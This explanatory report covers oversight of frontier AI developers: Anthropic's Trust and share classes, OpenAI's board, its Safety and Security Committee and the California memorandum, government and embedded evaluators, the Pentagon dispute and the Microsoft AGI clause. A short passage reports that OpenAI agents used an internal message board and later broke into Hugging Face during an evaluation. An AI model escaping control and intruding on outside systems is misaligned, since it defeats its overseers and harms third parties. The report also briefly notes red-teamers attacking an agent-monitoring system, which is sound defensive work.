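Version 3.2 of the safety policy, from April 2026, gave the Trust narrower powers to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history. These powers are useful because trustees who relied entirely on management's briefings would find it hard to know when to object. But after consulting the Trust, the board can change the policy that grants these powers, whereas the right to elect directors comes from the charter.

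### Founders and overlapping boards

A founder who controls most of the votes can replace directors who oppose him. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman and holds a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Elon Musk runs and controls SpaceX, and through it xAI. A safety committee at either company could tell its founder not to release a model, and he might listen, but its members would know that he could vote them out. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes, though neither is chief executive. Microsoft has no controlling stockholder.

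Anthropic's founders will have less power over who sits on their company's board than Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk, to whom Lichtenberg (2026) compares them in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Under the registration statement, Anthropic will have five classes of common stock and sell only one to the public. Just before the sale completes, a company owned by the seven co-founders is to receive one share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. That share will let the founders defeat stockholder proposals they dislike and choose the directors whom the Trust does not, but those directors will not be a majority of the board. Anthropic began presenting the offering to investors on 10 November 2026, according to its *Announcements*.

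Founder control can also protect a commitment. Investors who want Anthropic to drop an expensive safeguard will not be able to outvote the founders, so they cannot force the change as long as the founders and the Trust want to keep the safeguard. But outside stockholders lose the power to insist on a safeguard that the founders want to abandon.

OpenAI's nonprofit board oversees the company, but Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that every member except Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, also sat on the company's board. The restructuring agreements required OpenAI to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board within a year, by late October. Ten months in, OpenAI had not named one. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

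The nonprofit's board can still oversee the company when the two boards share directors. Those directors owe separate duties to each body and know what the company is doing. But if the company's board approves a release, asking the nonprofit's board to reverse it means asking almost the same people to reject their own decision.

### The removal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole organisation, and investors had no vote on who sat on it. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Greg Brockman as its chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

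The board had the legal right to do this, but it lacked the support of the people it needed to keep the company running. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

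Within five days Altman had reached a deal to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events and concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety commitments than some people suggest, because the board did not accuse Altman of breaking one. If it had published evidence of a clear breach, it might have kept more of the staff on its side. The episode does show that the power to dismiss the chief executive is much weaker if the staff and the main supplier can leave with him. Smaller powers, such as asking for a model to be delayed, may be easier to use. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model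 to be delayed and had met no pushback.

### A worked example: the chief executive wants to release anyway

Suppose a new model is very good at breaking into computer systems. The safety staff conclude that the safeguards are too weak to meet the company's framework. The chief executive accepts that the risk is high but argues that holding the model back would achieve little, because a rival will release something similar within weeks.

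At OpenAI, these are the people who could object:

- The Safety Advisory Group gives advice, and the chief executive does not need its consent. It can recommend against release and put its reasons in writing, which would make the decision harder to defend to the directors.
- The SSC can stop the release. To do so it must know about the dispute in time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that its part-time members have dedicated staff to help them.
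- The company's board, which may consider only the mission here, can order the chief executive to wait, or dismiss him.
- The nonprofit's board can remove the company's directors. Because the boards overlap, this threat is most credible if the directors are already divided.

At Anthropic, the chief executive would need more people to agree:

- The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve the deployment. The officer can refuse, but is a member of staff. The policy requires Anthropic to maintain the position and does not protect the person in it from being replaced.
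- The board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, because the argument about the rival is a marginal risk analysis and plays a major role. Either can refuse. If the chief executive argued instead that the model was safe in absolute terms, the policy would only require him and the officer to inform them after approving the report.
- At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report. They cannot block anything, but they can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic must promptly tell the board if it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk.
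- The Trust can also remove the directors it elected and choose others, who could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This could take longer than the release itself.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, so it may release a model between two reports. In that case, the officer's approval is the check that most clearly applies before release.

A determined chief executive might try to change the framework first. At OpenAI, the leadership can do that after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, but the SSC could still halt the release because that power does not come from the framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer would have to propose the change together, and a majority of the board would have to approve it. The board would have to consult the Trust but could overrule its objections, even if the change abolished the Trust's right to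 approve decisions based on marginal risk. The Trust could then respond only by replacing the directors who had voted for the change.

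## An agreement a court can enforce: OpenAI and the attorneys general of California and Delaware

Before OpenAI restructured, its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could already halt a model's release under a resolution that the nonprofit's board had passed and could repeal. Since October 2025, OpenAI has also had a duty to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep that power in place. California's memorandum of understanding sets out the duty in 28 paragraphs, most of which a court could enforce.

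### What each side gave

OpenAI needed the restructuring because investors had put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company became a more conventional for-profit business, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. Under the company's first plan, the nonprofit would have become an ordinary minority shareholder with charitable projects in health, education and science.

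The attorneys general could object because OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation, is a charity. A charity has no owners who can sue if its directors misuse its assets, so the law gives a public official that power. California's Supervision Act makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The act also covers charities from other states that do business in California, such as OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware corporation.

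The extent of that authority was disputed. A petition to Attorney General Rob Bonta had raised the scope of his powers and whether California or Delaware law applied. In a May 2025 letter responding to the petition, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged those arguments and maintained that the company "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". The memorandum avoids much of the dispute because the nonprofit accepts the jurisdiction of the Superior Court in San Francisco (paragraph 24) and Delaware law governs its directors' duties (paragraph 5).

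In exchange for OpenAI's promises, Bonta agreed in paragraph 22 not to object. A promise not to press a legal objection can be consideration if the objection has some substance. Bonta's office had investigated for a year and a half, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025), and a challenge could have delayed the transaction.

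His promise also held only if OpenAI had not left out any material fact, its circumstances had not changed materially, and the nonprofit's board approved the deal. In paragraph 28 he reserves all his rights. If OpenAI had misled him, he could argue that he never gave up his objection. A judge would probably still be reluctant to unwind the restructuring, since SoftBank alone completed a $41 billion investment two months later.

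### Whom the memorandum binds

The California Attorney General (2025) signed the memorandum with the nonprofit. The PBC that runs the business is not a party, although many of the promises concern what it will do. If the PBC fails to publish a report, the attorney general's claim under the memorandum is against the nonprofit, for not making the company it controls do what the nonprofit promised.

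The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, through a special class of shares called Class N. Under paragraph 7, the PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of action, including changing its mission, selling material assets and creating new shares that can vote for directors.

The nonprofit has less control over removing directors than over appointing them. Paragraph 2 applies the word "sole" only to its power to appoint, although Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that it had sole power to do both. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), a two-thirds vote of the PBC's shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed. If every share carried one vote and the nonprofit opposed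 a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have had to support it. That is unlikely in an ordinary disagreement, but possible if a director's caution was costing every other investor money.

### The safety terms

Under paragraph 8, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. This excludes money as a reason but doesn't require the safest choice. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could honestly believe that releasing a model early would serve it by speeding up medical research or keeping a less careful rival from taking the lead. To prove a breach, the attorney general would need evidence of what the directors actually weighed, such as minutes or messages about a sales target. The paragraph doesn't define "safety and security issues", except to say that the phrase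 includes everything the SSC's members do in that role. Not For Private Gain says the rule should also expressly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

The SSC's contractual right of approval in paragraph 9 covers safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment", so it applies inside the company before a release. Under paragraph 11, the SSC can halt a release even if the model falls below OpenAI's risk thresholds. OpenAI therefore can't remove that power by raising the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework.

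Under paragraph 10, the SSC's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. The chair may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives the same information that the PBC's directors regularly get.

Suppose the Safety and Security Committee refuses to approve a model and OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) releases it anyway. The PBC would have broken its contract with the nonprofit, which could sue. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board and may have supported the release. California's attorney general isn't a party to that contract, but he could sue the nonprofit in San Francisco, arguing that it had promised him a committee with an effective right of approval and was letting the PBC ignore the committee's decision. The judge could order the nonprofit to enforce its contract with the PBC.

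An attorney general might have a claim even if OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had approved the release of a dangerous model. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorney general could intervene under charity law if the committee approved it for commercial reasons, because its members would have breached their duties to the mission. This claim would not depend on the memorandum, but the attorney general would have to prove the members' motives.

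### Where the text is weak

The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. The attorney general would have to ask for an injunction, and OpenAI would risk fines for contempt only if it then disobeyed the court. A late annual report would embarrass the company somewhat and might lead to a lawsuit.

The notice clauses vary widely in strength. Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice of a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days do not begin if the notice is incomplete, and under paragraph 20 the attorney general may hire experts to review the transaction at the nonprofit's expense. The notice period gives him three weeks to prepare a lawsuit under his other powers.

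Paragraph 11 requires only "advance notice" of changes to the SSC's authority and sets no number of days, so an email the evening before might satisfy it. Paragraph 9 is looser still, because it requires OpenAI to send the attorney general material amendments to the SSC's contract "promptly", which could be after they take effect.

He cannot veto such changes, but some would breach the memorandum even if he received notice. Under the memorandum, the SSC "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, so abolishing that power would be a breach. OpenAI has more freedom to narrow the committee's other work, such as its review of internal testing.

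OpenAI could also change how the committee behaves without changing its authority. Only the chair must stay off the PBC's board, and the memorandum guarantees Zico Kolter the position of chair only at the time of the restructuring. The nonprofit's board could replace him and his colleagues with more accommodating people, and paragraph 11 would not require notice if the committee's powers stayed the same.

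Outsiders also cannot read the full list of those powers, because paragraph 9 refers to a written consent of the nonprofit's board, dated 15 September 2024, that OpenAI has not published. The approval right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", so in a dispute the parties might have to prove what the committee was doing in the autumn of 2025. But the memorandum identifies the consent by date, so OpenAI cannot substitute a weaker resolution and claim that the memorandum meant that one.

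Paragraphs 2 and 7, on the nonprofit's control and its approval rights, apply only while it holds the Class N shares. Its board may give up those shares. This would very likely count as a change of control and require 21 days' notice, but not the attorney general's consent. The nonprofit would still be bound by the rest of the memorandum, including the clauses on the SSC, even though it could no longer control the company. Under paragraph 27, the memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing.

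The choice of verb can matter as much here as in a political pledge. Paragraph 8 states that the PBC's charter "contains" the rule about considering only the mission, and an opening recital describes the promises as steps OpenAI would implement as part of the restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the company performed paragraph 8 when it filed the charter, so deleting the rule later would not be a breach. Bonta would probably have the stronger argument, because the list of promises opens with "It is therefore agreed", the memorandum has no end date, and a rule that OpenAI could delete the next day would have done little for him. Adding "and will continue to contain" to paragraph 8 would have avoided the dispute.

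In its Charter, a statement of principles from before the restructuring, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Paragraph 4 requires the PBC to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

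### Delaware's Statement of No Objection

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained nearly the same promises in a different legal form. California's memorandum is an agreement signed by each party, with a named court and a termination clause. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, which is a decision by her office alone, on condition that OpenAI made certain commitments. OpenAI's acceptance of those conditions could also amount to a contract, but establishing that would take more argument than suing on California's memorandum.

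Delaware's attorney general may be able to sue without a contract. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity". If the nonprofit stopped supervising the PBC, she could sue in Delaware for breach of the directors' duties and use the broken conditions as evidence. The commitments would make that claim easier, because a judge could compare the directors' conduct with specific promises instead of a general duty of loyalty. Not For Private Gain quotes her warning that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom".

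The Delaware attorney general had her own lawyers and financial adviser and set her own conditions, so The Conversation understates her role when it describes the California memorandum as "endorsed" by her. The commitments in the two states' texts largely match, but Not For Private Gain compared them and found no Delaware counterpart to California's clauses on OpenAI's headquarters and on charitable assets in the state.

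### The first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. It judged that OpenAI had met five, and presumed it had met eight more because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially breached and one as partly met, and could not yet judge the other three. Outsiders could therefore confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments. The table shows the duties with a deadline or an easily checked result.

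| Duty | When | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| A second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board (14) | By 28 October 2026 | Met on 9 September 2026 |
| A public report on progress towards the mission (17) | At least once a year | Apparently none by early December 2026 |
| Three PBC board committees made up of independent directors (16) | No date | An audit committee has a chair; OpenAI had not confirmed the full membership of any of the three by September |
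| Meetings with the attorney general (18) | Quarterly with the PBC's senior staff, twice a year with the nonprofit's directors | Nothing about how often they take place |
| Training for directors who sit on both boards (21) | Every year | No confirmation |

Most of what the public knows about the SSC's record comes from Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Besides the two delays the committee formally requested, he described many occasions when it delayed a model by asking for more data before its final review. This is good evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings. But he spoke of requesting delays, not ordering them, and did not say publicly which models were involved or why. If OpenAI has always agreed to the committee's requests, that may be because the committee has real authority or because it requests only what the company finds easy to accept.

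His testimony, on 12 May 2026, also predates the committee's hardest test. OpenAI's researchers later found that the company's agents began using an internal message board to communicate that same day. Two months later, some of those agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

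The group cites the incident as a reason to doubt that OpenAI complies with paragraph 8. The inference is weak without more evidence. The clause governs what directors consider, and careless testing by staff does not show that any director put profit ahead of the mission. Records showing that the board knew of the escapes and let testing continue to meet a launch date would be much stronger evidence. California's November 2026 lawsuit is in the court that paragraph 24 names, but the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the memorandum.

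OpenAI met the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director seven weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the company from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government. He also joined the SSC. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he attends the PBC's board as a non-voting observer, which the clause allows because an observer isn't a director. California's paragraph 14 calls for one "current" nonprofit director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could have meant moving an existing director off the PBC's board. Delaware's condition requires only that two nonprofit directors not be on the PBC's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, though written by critics, accepts that Christiano's appointment satisfied the memorandum.

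Critics object that OpenAI did the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. That is a fair criticism of the structure the attorneys general accepted, but the overlap does not breach the agreement. Christiano is at least an unlikely choice if OpenAI wanted a quiet committee. On the day of his appointment, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

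Not For Private Gain expected OpenAI's annual report soon after late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. The clause requires a report "at least annually" but gives no starting date, so it is unclear whether the report is late. OpenAI could say that it will report after the end of the calendar year. Even so, the duty goes beyond Delaware's ordinary rule for PBCs, which requires a statement to stockholders only every two years. The memorandum requires the report to cover only progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain calls for it to explain how often the SSC has used its powers and what staff the SSC has.

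One of the group's more serious complaints is that the SSC appears to lack dedicated staff. Paragraph 13 requires the PBC to supply, free of charge, the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement between the two. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, but his answer is hard to reconcile with a structure in which the nonprofit's committee is supposed to be able to overrule the PBC.

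The critics also question the independence of the PBC's directors. Paragraph 15 requires a majority of directors to have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but lets the PBC's own board decide who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for the company, but others have business ties to it. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner, and that the director Adam D'Angelo holds shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Robin Vince, whose bank is an OpenAI customer, was to chair the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. If the board has found these directors independent, an attorney general challenging that finding would probably have to show that the board reached it unreasonably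 or in bad faith.

OpenAI has answered its critics mostly in general terms. Transformer quotes its claim that the restructuring produced "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". When CalMatters asked for details of the safeguards that would keep the nonprofit in control, the company did not respond. After California sued, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports on the Hugging Face incident, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Kolter was more specific when he testified under oath that nobody resisted the SSC's requests.

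OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public has made the weak points more urgent. In May 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Bonta to revisit the memorandum before the sale, according to the Economic Security Project. Neither Bonta nor OpenAI can rewrite it alone, but he could ask the company to agree to stronger terms. He would have the most bargaining power if the sale required a change to the PBC's charter that triggered the 21-day notice, because OpenAI would then want to assure investors that he did not intend to sue.

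## Agreements on testing, access and supply

Anyone can read OpenAI's memorandum with California, but most agreements under which outsiders test or buy AI models are private. For these, the public has to rely on the parties' announcements, which tend to describe the access an outsider gets but not how either side can end it.

### Testing by governments

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept the 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it reached further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

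Under the new agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. Developers may also supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions are useful because when a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusal.

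Neither CAISI nor the five companies appear to have published the agreements, so any terms on legal effect, confidentiality or termination can't be checked. The best public evidence on legal effect is still the 2024 news report that called the first two agreements "non-legally binding", and CAISI has renegotiated both since. If that description still holds, a company could stop supplying models at any time without breaching its agreement. Even if the agreements are contracts, they may be easy to leave, because federal agencies' research agreements commonly let either side withdraw on short notice. Anyone could request the text under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

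CAISI and the companies were free to change the 2024 terms between themselves. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies now owe more testing or less than they did in 2024.

The British government has been more open, publishing its memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025) and OpenAI (July 2025). Neither is legally binding. The memoranda describe broad cooperation, including work with the UK's AI Security Institute, but don't specify when the institute receives models, how long it may test them or what it may publish. If there are agreements on those points, they do not appear to be public.

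### Embedded evaluators

A private evaluator has no public authority, so it depends heavily on its contract. In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that month. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff.

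Anthropic followed its pledge with an agreement, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR this kind of access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six work under binding agreements and are walled off from other METR staff. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it presumably also stops METR colleagues from checking the team's conclusions against the raw evidence.

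Not every evaluator gets these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Known example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public | None reported |
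| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

In the first tier, Anthropic could suppress a critical report by withholding approval. It cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require what Reuters calls "narrowly defined redactions". How well this limit protects METR depends on how the redactions are defined, which is not public.

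There is already some reason to doubt that they are narrow. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its findings on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended significantly on evidence readers couldn't see.

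A right to redact anything non-public is hard to reconcile with a right to make only narrowly defined redactions. METR may have done this assessment under separate terms, but an outsider would have to see the contract to know. Anthropic's reason is plausible because publishing a faster way to build powerful models could make the world less safe. Anthropic would also lose its lead, and a reader can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction.

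METR has shown that it will criticise Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other faults, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions.

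### Who pays, and who can walk away

METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic, however, pays Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. The joint business group that Accenture and Anthropic have run since December 2025 would make it hard for Accenture to meet that condition.

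An evaluator that takes no fees still depends on the company for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot in which several developers took part. According to its process notes, METR sent participants a draft a week before publication "as a notice rather than a request for approval". But METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected its judgment. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases it refrained from making an unflattering claim.

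The pilot also gave companies a "silent exit option", meaning that a company could drop out without METR announcing it. This probably made it easier to recruit participants, but it gave away the evaluator's best protection. Suppose a developer ends an evaluator's access a week after reading a critical draft:

- If the contract lets either side leave on notice, the developer has not breached it.
- If the contract guaranteed six months of access, the evaluator could sue. An evaluator that charges no fee has little financial loss to claim, though, and a judge would be reluctant to order a company to keep unwelcome outsiders in its offices.
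- Confidentiality duties usually outlast the contract, so the evaluator might not be free to publish everything it had already learned.

A developer that withdraws an evaluator's access would mostly fear having to explain the withdrawal in public, so the evaluator needs an express right to announce that its access ended and when. METR has told Reuters that its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, access and other limits of its work. This promise is more useful than a silent exit but weaker than a right to announce a withdrawal on the day it happens.

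OpenAI was slower to turn its pledge into contracts. In October it was still "actively finalizing contracts with third-party safety assessors", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and promised details within weeks. It did allow a shorter project, in which an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, as METR (2026) reported on 22 October. A company can end such cooperation by not arranging another project.

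CNBC also reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what the company called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who have seen colleagues dismissed may say less to an evaluator. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. An access contract could go further and bar the company from punishing staff for what they say in those interviews.

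### When the customer wants a restriction removed

Evaluators usually want a developer to be more careful, but the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up two restrictions on how the military could use its Claude models. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025 and sought assurances that the military would not use the models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

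The talks failed. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and in early March the Defense Department formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government more commonly applies to companies linked to foreign adversaries. According to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, defense contractors must now certify that they don't use Anthropic's models in their military work.

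Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human involved, and that AI could allow surveillance of Americans on a new scale. In court it added that the government was punishing it for its views and had bypassed the normal process for cancelling a contract. The Pentagon answered that commanders have to know a model will perform a lawful task when they need it, and that Anthropic's restrictions left this uncertain.

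Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department relied on two statutes. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) identifies the statutes as 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which focuses on adversaries and malicious conduct, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers "any person" who might disrupt or manipulate the technology. This difference in wording helps explain why the two courts reached opposite results.

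In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco held that the designation under the first statute was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). She found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block tasks that the department considered necessary and authorised under the contract. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but held that the statute's application depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge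 Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The dissent has the stronger policy argument. If open restrictions count as manipulation, a supplier gains nothing by disclosing them, even though a customer is safer knowing about a limit in advance. But the majority's reading is the law in that court unless a higher authority reverses it. At the end of September, Anthropic was still considering whether to seek further review. The panel postponed the effect of its decision, but the court had refused months earlier to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Pentagon needs only one valid designation to exclude Claude from its work. Other federal agencies can still use the models.

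Anthropic kept both restrictions and lost the government as a customer. A usage limit in a contract entitles a developer to object if the customer violates it, but doesn't oblige the customer to keep buying. Federal contracts usually let the government cancel even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The designation did more damage than a cancellation would have, because it also restricted what other companies could buy from Anthropic.

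At the end of February 2026, as the government was breaking with Anthropic, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's basic demand and agreed to supply models for classified work. OpenAI said the department could use them for all lawful purposes, with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that referred to existing law and Pentagon policy. Critics objected that the government could loosen these limits by changing its own policy. In early March, OpenAI announced an amendment that expressly ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

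The amendment was an improvement, because an express ban stays in the contract even if the law becomes more permissive. But the word "intentional" is open to interpretation, and OpenAI has published only excerpts, so outsiders can't see who decides whether a use violates the ban or whether other clauses qualify it. OpenAI has said it could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms. The two parties could also agree to remove the ban, and the Americans it protects would have no say.

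### Microsoft, OpenAI and the expert panel

Microsoft and OpenAI instead tried letting outsiders settle a disputed question. In 2019 OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end once OpenAI reached AGI.

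According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare this too early. The Charter's definition gave little protection, because people could honestly disagree about whether a system met it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a report that a 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. That is easier to measure, but it tests earning power, which a company could achieve with many narrow products.

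In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. The table compares those terms (OpenAI, 2025) with the current ones (OpenAI, 2026).

| | October 2025 | Since 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
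| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap |
| Cloud services | OpenAI's programming interface only on Microsoft's Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Any provider, though products normally reach Azure first |

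The panel could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration. This suited Microsoft, because OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early and ending the payments. With a safety threshold, a developer instead gains by not admitting that its model has become dangerous. A panel set up for a safety commitment should therefore be able to open an inquiry and see the test results without waiting for the company to ask. The contract would also have to specify who appoints the members and how soon they must decide, which the October announcement did not.

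In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. In April they made the payments independent of technological progress, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer had any effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reaches the same conclusion, and cites a report that OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon set off the renegotiation. The contract isn't public, and the April announcement doesn't mention research methods, so the panel might conceivably still have a role in decisions about them.

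The panel apparently never had a declaration to verify. Its members, if the companies ever appointed any, were not parties to the contract and could not have stopped the companies from abolishing the panel. California's memorandum is harder to undo because one of its two parties is a public official with no stake in the business.

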